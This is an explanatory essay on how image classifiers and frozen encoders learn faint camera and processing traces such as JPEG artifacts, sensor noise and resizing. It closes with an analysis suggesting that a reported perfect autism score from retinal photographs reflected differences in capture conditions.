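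One way to allow for this is to count effective pixels, the number of independent pixels that would give an equally precise estimate. If the image has only 5,000 of them, the standard error grows to 0.04. The threshold is then 1.25 standard errors away, and the estimate falls on the wrong side about 11% of the time.

The correlation between neighbouring pixels can also be a trace of how a photograph was captured. Abecidan, Itier and colleagues (2026), in *Tackle CSM in JPEG Steganalysis with Data Adaptation*, processed the same raw file in two ways. The fine detail in neighbouring pixels tended to rise and fall together after noise reduction and to move in opposite directions after sharpening. A network could therefore detect a change in processing even if the total amount of grain stayed the same.

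Differences between subjects are a bigger obstacle. Pores, hairs and cloth also add fine variation, and the filter that isolates grain lets much of it through. If this makes the measured grain vary by 0.2 levels from scene to scene, the threshold is only a quarter of a standard deviation away, and the estimate is wrong about 40% of the time. Using more pixels doesn't help, because it only makes the measurement of each scene's grain more precise. If the scenes varied by 0.02 levels, the error would be about 1.7%.

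A classifier can therefore use faint traces of the capture conditions most easily when the subjects look alike. Photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, all show much the same arrangement of blood vessels on a fairly smooth background, whereas street scenes vary far more. Faint traces are also easier to use when they do not depend on the scene.

Even a weak trace can help a classifier. In the clinic's confounded collection, knowing the batch perfectly gave 85% accuracy. Guessing the batch with 11% errors would give about 78%, and with 40% errors 57%, compared with 50% for random guessing. A network can also combine traces: sixteen independent ones, each as weak as the one with 40% errors, would together identify the batch with only 16% errors.

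Camera forensics, which tries to identify the device that took a picture, shows the effect of pooling on real photographs. Hadwiger and Riess (2020), in *The Forchheim Image Database for Camera Identification in the Wild*, photographed the same 143 scenes with 27 phones and trained networks to tell 25 of the phones apart. They kept the training and test scenes separate, so the networks could not identify a phone by its subject matter. Guessing would score 4%. One network scored 71.4% on patches of 64 by 64 pixels, 84.9% when it combined 16 patches, and 93.1% when it combined up to 1,600 patches from an image. If the patches' errors had been independent, combining so many would have removed nearly all of them. The remaining 7% of errors suggest that patches from one picture share causes of error, much as pixels do in the grain example.

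The best networks reached 99.1% on whole images. One of them, EfficientNet-B5, was a general-purpose design that had started from training on everyday objects, and on single patches it outscored the networks built for forensics. (Encoders that nobody trained to recognise cameras also retain such traces, as Ramos and colleagues found.)

Hadwiger and Riess also tested camera identification on an older collection, VISION. Each phone in it had photographed its own surroundings, so the subject of a photograph was a shortcut to identifying the camera. EfficientNet-B5 scored 99.2% when they split the photographs at random, but 93.9% when they split each phone's photographs by time, which kept most near-duplicates out of the test set.

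### How the traces form

**JPEG compression** divides a picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and describes each block as a mixture of 64 fixed patterns, from an even tone to a fine checkerboard. The encoder divides each pattern's strength by a step size from a table, rounds the result to a whole number and stores it. If a pattern has a strength of 20 and the step size is 6, the encoder stores 3 and the decoder restores 18. With a step size of 5, the encoder stores 4 and the decoder restores 20.

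Over many blocks, the first table leaves strengths near 0, 6, 12 and 18, and the second leaves them near 0, 5, 10, 15 and 20, with gaps between them. The spacing depends on the table, not the subject. A 224 by 224 pixel image contains 784 such blocks, so the pattern of gaps has many chances to show. Because the encoder rounds each block separately, small jumps in brightness also appear at the block edges, every eight pixels. *Non-Semantic Evaluation of Image Forensics Tools* names these jumps and the rounding as the two traces of JPEG compression.

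**Demosaicing** leaves a finer repeating pattern. On most sensors, half the cells measure green, arranged like the black squares of a chessboard. Suppose each measured value has grain of 4.0 levels, and the chip fills in each missing green value with the average of the four around it. Averaging four independent values halves their grain, so the grain in the green values alternates between 4.0 and 2.0 from one pixel to the next.

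Real algorithms are more elaborate, but they also leave a periodic pattern. *Media Forensics and DeepFakes* (2020) notes that this pattern is specific to the camera model, and that periodic signals produce strong peaks when an analyst breaks the image down into spatial frequencies. Most traces of this kind are too subtle to see.

**Sharpening** leaves halos, which are a thin dark line on one side of an edge and a thin bright line on the other. For example, the brightness at an edge might jump from 100 to 140. Averaging each pixel with the one on either side gives a blurred copy in which the last dark pixel is 113.3 and the first bright pixel is 126.7. Adding half the difference between the original and the blurred copy (κ = 0.5) back to the original turns the 100 into 93.3 and the 140 into 146.7.

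If an update raises κ from 0.50 to 0.55, each of these pixels moves by another 0.7 levels. Nobody would notice this shift, but it occurs along every edge of that height. The halo depends on the edge's contrast, so it is easiest to measure when all the pictures contain similar edges, such as retinal blood vessels.

**Colour casts** come from the lamp and from white balance. Raising the red channel by 1% moves a red value of 120 to 121.2. Averaging over 50,176 pixels would measure that change very precisely, but the subjects' own colours also affect the average. If the average red value varies by 15 levels from one photograph to the next, a threshold on red alone would pick the wrong batch 48% of the time. A small colour cast is therefore a poor clue in a mixed collection, though it is much more useful when every picture shows the same kind of tissue under the same kind of lamp.

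**Fixed sensor noise** arises because the cells of a sensor are not quite identical. Some respond slightly more strongly to light than others, and the differences stay the same from picture to picture. Forensic examiners call this photo-response non-uniformity (PRNU). A standard model of the sensor's output is

reading = (1 + K) × light + other noise

where K is a cell's small, permanent error. To estimate K, an examiner takes a set of photographs from one camera and subtracts a denoised copy from each. What remains contains grain, some leftover detail and the fixed pattern. Combining many photographs averages out the grain and the detail.

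Suppose the cells' errors are typically 0.5%, or 0.6 levels at a brightness of 120, well below the grain of 4.0 levels. To test a new picture, the examiner multiplies its remainder by the expected pattern at each pixel and adds up the products. Over 50,176 independent pixels, the sum for a true match would be about 34 standard errors above zero, since √50,176 × 0.6 / 4.0 = 33.6. Scene detail adds noise to this sum but should not line up with the pattern, so the trace hardly depends on the subject.

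Photo-response non-uniformity (PRNU) identifies an individual sensor, so it could reveal the batch if a clinic used one camera for its patients and another for its healthy volunteers. It would not reveal a software update, which leaves the sensor unchanged. PRNU is also tied to exact positions in the frame, so a convolutional network that trains on randomly placed crops would have difficulty using it. JPEG and demosaicing patterns are easier to use because they repeat across the whole frame.

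In *Using Set Covering to Generate Databases for Holistic Steganalysis*, Abecidan, Itier and colleagues (2022) provide a rough ranking of the steps that firmware controls. They processed 1,115 raw files from one camera model in 243 ways and trained programs to detect messages hidden in tiny pixel changes, a task that depends heavily on an image's noise. Noise reduction, sharpening and shrinking made the biggest differences between the resulting collections, while demosaicing made much less difference.

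In one comparison, only the noise-reduction setting differed. A detector trained on pictures without noise reduction was wrong on 5% of similar pictures, but on 77% of those with the maximum setting, which is worse than guessing. This is an extreme case, because the photographs were taken at high gain and had plenty of noise to remove, and a viewer might well see the difference between the two settings. But it shows that a detector of faint signals can fail when one processing setting changes.

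### Phone software and the camera's fingerprint

PRNU worked very well on older cameras. In a test on more than a million images from 6,896 cameras, examiners compared images with camera fingerprints and counted a score above 60 as a match. They matched 97.6% of images to the right camera, with about one false match in 100,000 comparisons.

Image processing has since made the fingerprint less reliable. *Empirical Evaluation of PRNU Fingerprint Variation for Mismatched Imaging Pipelines* (2020) ran images through 13 processing pipelines, including photo-editing programs and neural networks. Fingerprints of the same sensor estimated through different pipelines had an average correlation of only 0.38. Detection results for large image patches remained similar with conventional software, but not with the neural networks.

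Phones also add their own patterns. Vázquez-Padín, Pérez-González and Martín-Del-Río (2025), in *Diagonal Artifacts in Samsung Images*, found the same faint diagonal pattern in images from the international versions of the Galaxy S9, S9+, S10 and S10+, but not from the American versions, which have a different chip. Two lenses on the same phone, each with its own sensor, produced the same pattern, and raw files did not contain it. The pattern must therefore come from processing, though the researchers could not identify the step. It was stronger in flat areas than in textured ones, so it again shows more clearly in photographs of smooth subjects. Newer Galaxy S phones no longer seem to produce it, but the Galaxy A56, released in 2025, still produces a diagonal pattern.

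Another pattern, whose origin is clearer, comes from portrait mode on iPhones. This mode blurs the background, which removes its natural grain, so the software adds artificial grain to make the blur look realistic. Vázquez-Padín, Pérez-González and Pérez-Miguélez (2025), in *Apple's Synthetic Defocus Noise Pattern*, found that this grain comes from a fixed pattern, which the phone scales according to brightness and gain. By searching for the pattern, they recognised 401 of 402 portrait-mode pictures, with no false alarms on 9,677 others. They also found it in about 18% of the 12-megapixel photographs in the uncropped version of FFHQ, the popular face dataset that Grommelt and colleagues used.

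The pattern changes with the phone model and with iOS, Apple's phone software. Early portraits from the iPhone X did not match the pattern from an iPhone X running iOS 16.6. The iPhone 11 Pro's pattern under iOS 13 matched its pattern under iOS 17 only after a left-to-right flip. This is good evidence that software updates can replace a hidden pattern while the hardware stays the same. However, the evidence applies only to the blurred parts of pictures taken in portrait mode, which a clinic would not normally use.

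Evidence about ordinary photographs is newer and less certain. *A New Hope for PRNU on Modern Smartphones?* (Loison, Bammey and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 recent phones, grouped by model and software version, using 20 pictures to estimate each fingerprint and 20 to test it. Keeping false matches down to 5% required score thresholds between 213 and 2,652, compared with the old value of 60. The thresholds had to be this high because phones with the same model and software share a pattern that raises the score of every comparison.

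The team then subtracted from each score the picture's average score against the other phones in its group. For the iPhone 17 Pro Max with iOS 26.1, the share of true matches found at that 5% rate rose from 11.2% to 93.8%. The shared pattern had masked the sensor's own noise without erasing it. The method assumes that the right phone is among the candidates, and each group had only two to six phones.

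For a classifier, the shared pattern may be the more dangerous of the two, because every phone in a batch has it. Match scores also differed between software versions on the same iPhone model. The threshold for 5% false matches was 213 under iOS 26.0.1, 1,527 under 26.1 and 314 under 26.2. Updates to the camera pipeline could explain this, but Loison and colleagues point out that the scenes differed too. The phones and their owners were also different. Comparing photographs of the same scenes, taken with the same phones before and after an update, would show whether the update caused the difference.

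There is little large-scale evidence about the newest processing, in which neural networks remove noise, reduce motion blur and merge several frames. In *LAION-Mobile*, von Stryk and Keuper (2026) collected 935,399 phone photographs from the web and ran twelve detectors of generated images on a sample. With thresholds set on recent generated pictures, the detectors labelled between 17% and 91% of the real photographs as fake. Most of the photographs came from phones that predate neural processing or used little of it, so these errors give little evidence about its effect. Only 212 of the 675,816 photographs from phones with a known release date came from models released in 2021 or later.

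### What survives cropping and resizing

Photographs are usually cropped or shrunk before a classifier receives them. Cropping doesn't change the remaining pixel values, so its main effect is to leave fewer pixels to average. Shrinking merges neighbouring pixels, which removes the finest patterns first. The effects below follow mostly from how each trace forms.

| Trace | After cropping | After shrinking |
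|---|---|---|
| Colour cast | Survives | Survives |
| Sharpening halos | Survive | Thin halos fade, wide ones last longer |
| Strength of grain | Survives, with a less precise estimate | Weakens sharply |
| JPEG blocks and gaps | Survive, but the grid may shift | Mostly disappear |
| Demosaicing pattern | Survives, but may shift by a pixel | Mostly disappears |
| Fixed sensor noise | Survives, but needs realigning | Weakens, and needs rescaling |

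The grain example depends on whether the photograph is shrunk first. Suppose a program takes a square 3,024 pixels wide from a phone photograph and shrinks it to 224 by averaging. Each new pixel combines about 180 old ones, which reduces independent grain from 4.0 levels to about 0.3. The program usually rounds to whole levels, so grain this faint is easily hidden by scene detail. The difference between 4.0 and 3.9 levels would be much more useful to a classifier that receives full-resolution crops.

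Coarse patterns survive shrinking better than fine ones. This may be why the grain that Apple adds, which is smoother than pure pixel-by-pixel noise, survives when a picture is moderately shrunk. Vázquez-Padín and colleagues sent 48 portraits through WhatsApp, which reduced them from 12 megapixels to 2 and compressed them, and could still distinguish them perfectly from ordinary photographs. Detection began to fail only when they shrank the pictures to a quarter of their width and height and compressed them at JPEG quality 80.

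Camera identification can fail on photographs shared through apps, but training on altered photographs makes it more robust. Hadwiger and Riess uploaded their photographs to Facebook, Instagram, Telegram, Twitter and WhatsApp, then tested networks on the copies. EfficientNet-B5 identified the correct phone for 99.1% of the originals but only between 4.6% and 9.8% of the copies, which is close to guessing. They then retrained it on randomly resized and compressed photographs, with no copies from the apps. Its accuracy on the copies rose to between 51% and 93%, depending on the app, and it still scored 98.0% on the originals.

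The first network had relied on fragile traces, although sturdier ones were available. Random resizing and compression are often used to prevent shortcuts, but here they made the network better at recognising cameras in altered pictures, because it was trained to identify the camera. In a collection where the camera is confounded with the label, the same precautions could push a classifier towards traces that are harder to remove.

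## Why do image models pick up the camera and the processing?

Hadwiger and Riess trained their networks to recognise phones. The output of a general-purpose encoder often contains traces of the camera and the processing too, even though nobody trained it to recognise them. Developers usually train such an encoder once, on a very large collection of images, and then freeze it so that its internal numbers no longer change. Other people build classifiers on its output, and all of those classifiers can use any capture traces it contains.

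### What frozen encoders retain

Ramos and colleagues examined 47 frozen encoders trained in three ways. Supervised encoders learned to name the object in a labelled photograph. Vision-language encoders, such as CLIP, learned to match images with their captions. Self-supervised encoders, such as DINOv2, learned, without labels or captions, to give similar output for altered copies of the same picture.

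The researchers tested each encoder with a linear probe, a small classifier that receives the encoder's output instead of the image. For each possible answer, the probe multiplies every number in the output by a weight and adds up the products, then picks the answer with the highest total. Training the probe changes only these weights. A classifier this simple could do little with raw pixels, so if it can identify an image's compression setting, the encoder must already have extracted most of that information.

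To test processing, the team used ImageNet, a standard collection of over a million web images in 1,000 classes, and iNaturalist, a collection of photographs of species. They processed each training photograph with a randomly chosen setting, so its subject could not reveal the setting. The options were six JPEG settings, three strengths of sharpening and three sizes (original, half and double). With the most sensitive vision-language encoders, the probe identified the setting more than 80% of the time on ImageNet for all three kinds of processing. Guessing would score 17% for JPEG and 33% for the other two. The hardest task was to identify which of four formulas had computed the new pixels during resizing, but the best encoders still scored well above the 25% expected from guessing. Self-supervised encoders generally retained the least information about processing.

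Not all these differences were subtle. The strongest sharpening is equivalent to κ = 3 in the formula given earlier, six times the value in the halo example. The JPEG settings are better evidence about faint traces, because all six used fairly high quality levels (75, 85 or 95) and the photographs had already been compressed before the experiment.

Researchers can't assign cameras to existing photographs at random. Ramos and colleagues therefore collected 356,459 photographs from Flickr, taken between 2000 and 2024, with the camera data intact in their files. They limited the number of photographs from each photographer and used different photographers for the training and test sets. But the subject of a photograph could still indicate which camera took it, as it did in the VISION collection.

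To prevent this, the team masked the central 95% of every picture, leaving only a thin frame around the edge. With that much masked, the encoders could no longer recognise the objects in ImageNet photographs. The probe still identified the camera's manufacturer more often than the 11% expected from guessing among nine. Its accuracy was above 20% with every vision-language encoder and above 30% with some, but never above 30% with a self-supervised one. These scores are low, though the probe had very little of each picture to use. A strip of sky or grass could still hint at the subject, so the masking reduced the problem but did not remove it. Accuracy was higher on unmasked photographs, where the subject could have helped much more.

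### When a trace changes the answer

A probe shows that a trace is present in an encoder's output, but not that the trace affects the encoder's normal uses, such as recognising objects. Ramos and colleagues tested for this effect with the nearest-match classification described earlier.

Suppose the test image shows a dog and has JPEG quality 95. In the "pos-same" condition, the training pictures of that kind of dog also have quality 95, and all the others have quality 75. In "neg-same", these qualities are swapped. Both conditions use the same subjects, so only the processing can explain a difference in accuracy. In the clinic example, pos-same resembles a sick person photographed after the firmware update, when most of the training photographs of sick people were taken, and neg-same resembles a sick person photographed before it.

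For the sensitive encoders, matching compression made the right class easier to find in pos-same and harder to find in neg-same. JPEG settings had the largest effect, followed by sharpening and resizing, while the resizing formula hardly mattered. Vision-language encoders were again the most affected. The researchers deliberately made the conditions extreme by rebuilding the training set around each test image. The results therefore show how much a trace can change the prediction, but not how often this happens in ordinary use.

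To test the effect of the camera, the team photographed 730 objects and scenes twice from the same angle, once with a phone and once with an older digital camera. Each encoder was given one photograph, the query, and had to find its partner from the other device among distractors showing other scenes. When the distractors came from the same type of device as the partner, the camera gave no misleading clue. In the other condition they came from the same type as the query, so they shared the camera's effects with it while the correct partner did not.

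Every encoder did worse in the second case. One that had found the right partner almost every time now found it less than 85% of the time. The subject is much better controlled in these pairs than in Flickr photographs, so this is strong evidence that the type of camera can distort similarity. It is weaker evidence about invisible traces, because most of the phones were released in 2018 or later and the cameras in 2014 or earlier, and a person might well notice differences in colour, sharpness or background blur.

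### Where the sensitivity comes from

Ramos and colleagues suspected that part of the cause was how developers alter training images. Self-supervised training usually includes strong random changes to colour and sharpness, which make capture traces less reliable, while vision-language training often does not. When the team added such changes to the training of a CLIP-style encoder, the probe became much worse at identifying the processing, though the effect on camera data was smaller and less consistent. This can't be the whole explanation, because the vision-language encoder SigLIP retained relatively little about JPEG settings even though it was trained without such changes. It also doesn't explain why a network would extract the traces at all.

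*Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues, August 2026) tested the idea that capture traces help with the training task because some subjects tend to be photographed or processed in particular ways. It first measured the association between JPEG settings and class in two versions of ImageNet. Cramér's V was 0.047 in the standard version and 0.067 in ImageNet-21k, which has about 14 million images in some 21,800 classes.

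Part of each value is probably noise, because with many classes and a limited number of images, chance alone makes the settings differ slightly between classes. For collections of these sizes, the usual formula would give a V of about 0.03 and 0.04 even if settings and classes were unrelated. Subtracting the expected noise from chi-squared leaves a V of about 0.04 and 0.05, so the larger collection still seems to have the stronger association, but both are weak.

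Networks trained on ImageNet-21k retained more capture traces than networks of the same design trained on standard ImageNet, and the traces interfered more with object recognition. This fits the explanation, but the two datasets also differ in size and classes, and the training methods differed slightly.

Stojnić and colleagues therefore planted associations of known strength. They assigned each ImageNet class one of 22 JPEG settings. In one run, for example, 80% of the pictures in each class received the class's own setting and the rest received a random one, which gave a V of about 0.8. They trained a new network from scratch for each strength and compared the results:

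- With no association, a probe could identify JPEG settings only slightly better than by guessing, and less well than with a network trained on the original ImageNet. As the association grew stronger, the probe's accuracy rose.
- The probe also became better at identifying resizing, camera manufacturer and lens aperture, although nobody had tied these to the classes. The network had apparently become more sensitive to fine pixel patterns in general.
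- Processing interfered more with object recognition, as measured by the difference between pos-same and neg-same accuracy.
- On ordinary test pictures, weak associations did no noticeable harm, but strong ones reduced accuracy. On test pictures with the same planted association, accuracy increased.

The results were similar with other network designs, and when the team planted associations with image size instead of compression. Only the strength of the association varied, so this is good evidence that such associations cause sensitivity. It is weaker evidence for how much of an ordinary encoder's sensitivity they explain, since even a planted V of 0.1 is about twice the value measured in standard ImageNet.

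The evidence on cameras comes from Re-LAION-2B, a large collection of captioned web images, about 40 million of which still had camera data. Stojnić and colleagues sorted the captions into 6,238 topics and found that, for example, photographs of football tended to have longer focal lengths than photographs of plots of land. They then selected three sets of 6.4 million images each and measured the association (V) between topic and camera data (manufacturer, aperture, exposure and ISO). V was 0.255 in a random selection. Keeping only the most common topics for each combination of camera data raised it to 0.396, and evening out the topics lowered it to 0.166.

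CLIP-style networks trained on the 0.396 set were consistently the most easily misled by capture traces, and those trained on the 0.166 set tended to be the least easily misled. The 0.166 set also gave the best object recognition. The probe results were less conclusive, so it is unclear whether stronger associations made the networks retain more camera information. Choosing images by topic and camera also changes which photographs a network trains on, so this experiment isolates the cause less well than the one with recompressed ImageNet pictures.

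Stojnić and colleagues also trained a network on pictures generated by Stable Diffusion, all stored with the same JPEG settings so that compression could not reveal their class. A probe of this network still identified JPEG settings with 30% accuracy and resizing with 62%, compared with 37% and 63% for a network trained on the original ImageNet. They suggest that the generator reproduced capture traces from its training photographs, along with the associations between those traces and the subject. Alternatively, recognising fur or leaves may require filters for fine texture that also respond to compression. The experiment does not separate these explanations, so associations may add to a sensitivity that object recognition already produces.

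### Can a network name the collection an image came from?

Related experiments compare whole collections, each with its own sources and processing. In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, Torralba and Efros (2011) trained a simple classifier to name which of 12 collections an image came from. It scored 39%, against 8% for guessing. With only cropped pictures of cars from five collections, a classifier still scored 61%, against 20% for guessing. Much of this accuracy had little to do with cameras. For example, one collection favoured side views of cars and another had many racing cars. Torralba and Efros distinguish selection bias, which affects what people choose to include, from capture bias, by which they mean photographers' habits in framing an object.

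*A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (Liu and He, 2024) repeated the game with three much larger and more varied collections: YFCC, which comes from Flickr, and CC and DataComp, which come from the wider web. After training on a million images from each, a network identified the source of new images with 84.7% accuracy, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Twenty machine learning researchers, who could browse the labelled training images for as long as they liked, averaged 45.4%. A network with only 7,000 adjustable numbers, compared with tens of millions in common image networks, scored 72.4%.

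Liu and He doubted that hidden processing traces were the main cue. When they blurred every image, added noise or changed the colours, then retrained the network, accuracy stayed between 75% and 81%. Shrinking the images to 32 by 32 pixels reduced accuracy to 68.4%. The network's output was also somewhat useful for recognising objects, which suggests it had learned something about content.

Zeng, Yin and Liu tried to separate the cues by removing most of the information from each image before training (*Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, 2024). Their reference score was slightly lower because they trained for less time.

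| What the classifier received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original images | 82.0% |
| Fine detail only | 79.2% |
| Images compressed and rebuilt by another network | 77.4% |
| Outlines of objects | 73.2% |
| Coarse structure only | 70.4% |
| Long written descriptions | 66.1% |
| Short written descriptions | 63.8% |
| Average colour of the image | 48.5% |
| Nothing (guessing) | 33.3% |

The written descriptions are the best evidence that the collections differ in content. A program generated them from the images, and the classifier saw only the text. Some capture conditions might still come through, for instance if a description mentions a black-and-white photograph, but a JPEG setting almost certainly would not. The descriptions also weaken the argument that networks do much better than people at this task because they use something people can't see. A classifier that read only one-sentence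 descriptions also beat the people by a wide margin, probably because it had learned from far more examples how often each subject appears in each collection.

Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, argue that the main cue is each image's original size. Resizing every image to 224 by 224 pixels leaves traces of its original size, as with GenImage, and these collections differ in their mix of sizes. Blurring or recolouring an image after resizing may not remove those traces.

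The most convincing test used computer-generated textures. When the textures were 100 by 100 pixels, a size common in DataComp, three trained networks assigned between 75% and 83% of them to DataComp. When the textures were 640 by 640, a size common in CC, the networks assigned between 49% and 57% of them to CC. The textures had no subject matter, so the networks must have been responding to size or to the effects of resizing.

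The other tests are harder to interpret. Shrinking the images to 112 pixels before enlarging them to 224 reduced accuracy from about 85% to about 70%, but it also removed real detail. Networks scored 88% to 89% on "residual images", which contain only the difference between an image and a copy that has been resized and then restored to its original size, but that difference includes the outlines of objects.

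Saleknia and Sabokrou then grouped the images by the similarity of their DINOv2 output, without using the collection labels. Because the groups matched the collections with only 47% accuracy, they concluded that the collections differ little in content. That conclusion is too strong, because grouping finds the broadest divisions among images, such as people and landscapes, and can miss the difference between two collections that contain both in different proportions. The same method scored 50%, no better than guessing, at separating originals from artificially sharpened copies, although a linear probe on the same output scored 77%. Grouping can therefore miss differences that a trained classifier can detect, and these may include differences in content as well as processing.

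Both content and processing therefore contribute, but the experiments do not show how much each contributes. The cues overlap, so the 66% from descriptions cannot simply be subtracted from the 82% for whole images. The experiments also do not isolate the camera, because websites and dataset builders resize and compress pictures too. Older collections of single objects allow a more direct test. According to *Identifying Bias in Deep Neural Networks Using Image Transforms* (2024), Model and Shamir cut a small, seemingly blank patch of background from each picture in 2015. The patch excluded the object, much as Noyan's eight pixels excluded the leaves.

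### Why training favours simple cues

A network may use compression or grain even when the content of the image is also available, partly because neural networks tend to learn the simplest cue that predicts the labels. This tendency is called simplicity bias.

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, demonstrated it with pictures made of two parts. The top half showed a handwritten 0 or 1, and the bottom half showed a car or a truck. Zeros always appeared with cars and ones with trucks, so either half was enough to identify the class. The researchers then shuffled one half among the test pictures. Accuracy fell to chance when they shuffled the digits but hardly changed when they shuffled the vehicles, which showed that the network had learned to use only the digits.

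In their artificial datasets, Shah and colleagues count a cue as simpler when the boundary that best separates the classes has fewer straight pieces. A threshold on one number needs only one piece. In one dataset, the networks relied on such a cue even though it could give at most 95% accuracy and more complicated cues could give 100%. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, proved that small networks similarly depend mainly on a simple cue that separates the classes, however many complicated ones are also available.

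Training helps to explain this, because each step changes the network's internal numbers slightly to reduce its errors. Measuring grain takes only one small filter and an average, so training can find this cue early. Recognising a diseased patch of skin may require several layers to work together. By the time they do, the simple cue may already have removed most of the errors, leaving little to drive further learning. *Overcoming Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks using a Feature Sieve* (2023) describes simple features blocking complex ones in this way, but notes that the simple feature is sometimes the right one, so a model that prefers redness does no harm if redness is the best sign of a disease.

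More data can change which cue a network uses. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the labels. For N training examples, the cost of a rule in bits is

total cost = length of the rule + N × average uncertainty left per label

This calculation predicts that networks will learn a short, rough rule when there are few training examples, and may learn a longer, more accurate one when there are many. In experiments with coloured digits, networks switched between cues in the predicted order.

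The clinic's confounded collection shows what this might mean for firmware. Suppose a rule based on the firmware takes 100 bits to describe and one based on the skin takes 1,000. These lengths are invented, but the uncertainty per label follows from the earlier figures. It is about 0.60 bits when the batch is known and about 0.40 bits with a skin rule that is 92% accurate. For 1,000 photographs, describing the rule and the remaining uncertainty takes about 700 bits with the firmware rule and 1,400 with the skin rule, so the firmware rule gives the shorter description. The skin rule would give the shorter one above about 4,500 photographs.

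But a network can also use both rules. The combined rule takes 1,100 bits and leaves only about 0.28 bits per label, if the skin rule is equally accurate in both batches. It needs fewer total bits than the firmware rule once there are a little over 3,000 photographs, and the skin rule alone never needs the fewest. Collecting more photographs with the same confounding would therefore teach the network about skin without removing the firmware cue. Marty and colleagues find that a limited amount of data can protect a network from learning unreliable cues, but only if those cues are complicated, and many capture traces are not.

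### Traces that are present but unused

A probe tests whether a trace is present, but not whether the network's answers depend on it. Shah and colleagues tested for that dependence by shuffling a cue among the test pictures.

Stojnić and colleagues found a case where a network picked up traces of JPEG settings but made little use of them. They trained one ResNet50 network on ordinary ImageNet and another on pictures in which they had deliberately linked JPEG settings strongly to the object labels. They then attached a probe to the output of each network's five successive blocks of layers. In both networks, the probe could already identify JPEG settings well after two blocks, and its accuracy improved again after the third. In the deeper blocks, its accuracy fell in the ordinary network but kept rising in the other. The ordinary network had discarded much of the trace because it was of little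 use for naming objects. The planted link made the trace useful, so training preserved it up to the final answer. Resizing followed the same pattern, although the team had not linked it to the labels.

A trace of the processing in an encoder's output can cause errors later, even if it has not affected any earlier use of the encoder. The probe is a new classifier trained on the frozen encoder's output, and it shows that a few weights are enough to recover the processing. If the clinic trained a skin classifier on the same output with its confounded photographs, training would favor those same weights. The firmware could then determine some of the classifier's answers.

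## Was the perfect autism score from retinal photographs a capture effect?

Kim, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Development of Deep Ensembles to Screen for Autism and Symptom Severity*, trained networks to distinguish autistic children from other children using retinal photographs, and reported an AUROC of 1.00. But the two groups' photographs came from different periods and different departments, so the networks could have separated the groups by capture conditions. They probably did, although nobody has shown which cue they used.

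The team at Severance Hospital in Seoul wanted a quick screening test because diagnosing autism from behaviour takes doctors a lot of time and requires trained staff. The retina grows from the same tissue as the brain, and earlier studies had found differences in autistic people's retinas. For comparison, Kim and colleagues cite a caregiver questionnaire for toddlers that detects 83% of autistic children and correctly rules out autism in 94% of the others.

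### How the networks scored

The study covered 958 children and adolescents, 479 autistic and 479 controls matched for age and sex. Each group contributed 945 photographs. The team combined the outputs of five convolutional networks of the same design, but single networks also scored 1.00. The team set aside 15% of the children at random for testing. It kept photographs of a child's two eyes on the same side of the split, so the networks could not succeed by recognising a child they had already seen.

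The team also trained networks to separate more severely autistic children from the rest of the autistic group. It measured severity with the ADOS-2, in which a trained professional observes the child, and with the SRS-2, a questionnaire that a caregiver usually fills in.

| Task | Photographs | AUROC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autistic or control | 1,890 | 1.00 | 1.00–1.00 |
| Severity by ADOS-2 | 305 | 0.74 | 0.67–0.80 |
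| Severity by SRS-2 | 556 | 0.44 | 0.38–0.50 |

The interval in the first row makes the result look more certain than it is. Kim and colleagues estimated it by repeatedly drawing new samples from their test results, and results without errors can only yield samples without errors. The test set held about 72 autistic children and 72 controls. A network that classified all 72 autistic children correctly could still plausibly have a true miss rate as high as 4%. Even a 4% miss rate would be extraordinary, so luck in a small test does not explain the result.

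### Two ways of collecting photographs

The child psychiatry department recruited the autistic group between April and October 2022. The controls' photographs came from the eye department's files and were taken between December 2007 and February 2023.

The article gives this range but not the number of control pictures from each year. If the control pictures were spread evenly over the 183 months, about 36 of the 945 would come from the seven months when the autistic group was recruited. Cramér's V between period and label would then be about 0.96, compared with 0.70 in the skin clinic's confounded collection. A program using only whether a picture came from those seven months would reach an AUROC of 0.98.

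Staff may have photographed all the autistic children in one room and all the controls in another. *About Those “AI Can Diagnose Autism!” Claims* (2024), a critique on the autism website Thinking Person's Guide to Autism, quotes a passage from the study. According to the passage, staff photographed autistic children in a welcoming space set aside for them, "distinct from a general ophthalmology examination room", and photographed the controls in the general room. The passage is not in the main article and probably comes from the supplement, which the article cites for a description of the "retinal imaging environment".

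A retinal camera lights the eye with its own flash, so the lamps in the room matter less than for a photograph of skin. A second room matters more if it had its own camera, settings or staff. The critique supposes that the equipment was probably different, but the quoted passage does not mention equipment. Even if there was only one camera in 2022, the eye department is unlikely to have used the same device and firmware for fifteen years.

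The control files also looked different because most had text panels giving the child's age, sex and examination date. Kim and colleagues cropped the top and bottom tenth of the images before training, which was sensible because a network could have used the panels to identify the controls. But the panels suggest that the control images had been through different software or a different export procedure from the autistic group's, and cropping would not remove any difference in colour, sharpness or original size.

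The team then resized every picture to 224 by 224 pixels. If the originals were much larger, as is usual for retinal cameras, mainly the coarser traces would have survived, such as colour casts and blur. Retinal photographs look so alike that these traces could be enough for a classifier to tell the groups apart. Resizing may also have made the eye's features slightly larger or flatter in one group, since the eye would have filled a different share of the picture if the panels took up part of the frame in the control files.

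### What the severity scores add

The article's severity results support the capture explanation. The autistic children were all photographed during the same seven months, and in the same dedicated room if the quoted passage is accurate, so capture conditions gave little clue to severity. The networks did far worse at predicting severity than at detecting autism, and on the SRS-2 task they did no better than guessing.

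This drop is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the severity tasks were harder in other ways. The ADOS-2 task had 305 photographs from roughly 155 children, with only about 23 children left for testing. The cutoff for severe autism was a score of 8, and the autistic group's scores averaged 7.0 with a standard deviation of 1.3, so many children were near the cutoff. Kim and colleagues suggest that the SRS-2 task failed because a caregiver completes the questionnaire in a few dozen minutes and may judge severity less accurately than a professional. A real retinal sign of autism might well distinguish autistic children from controls but be of little use for judging how severe their autism is.

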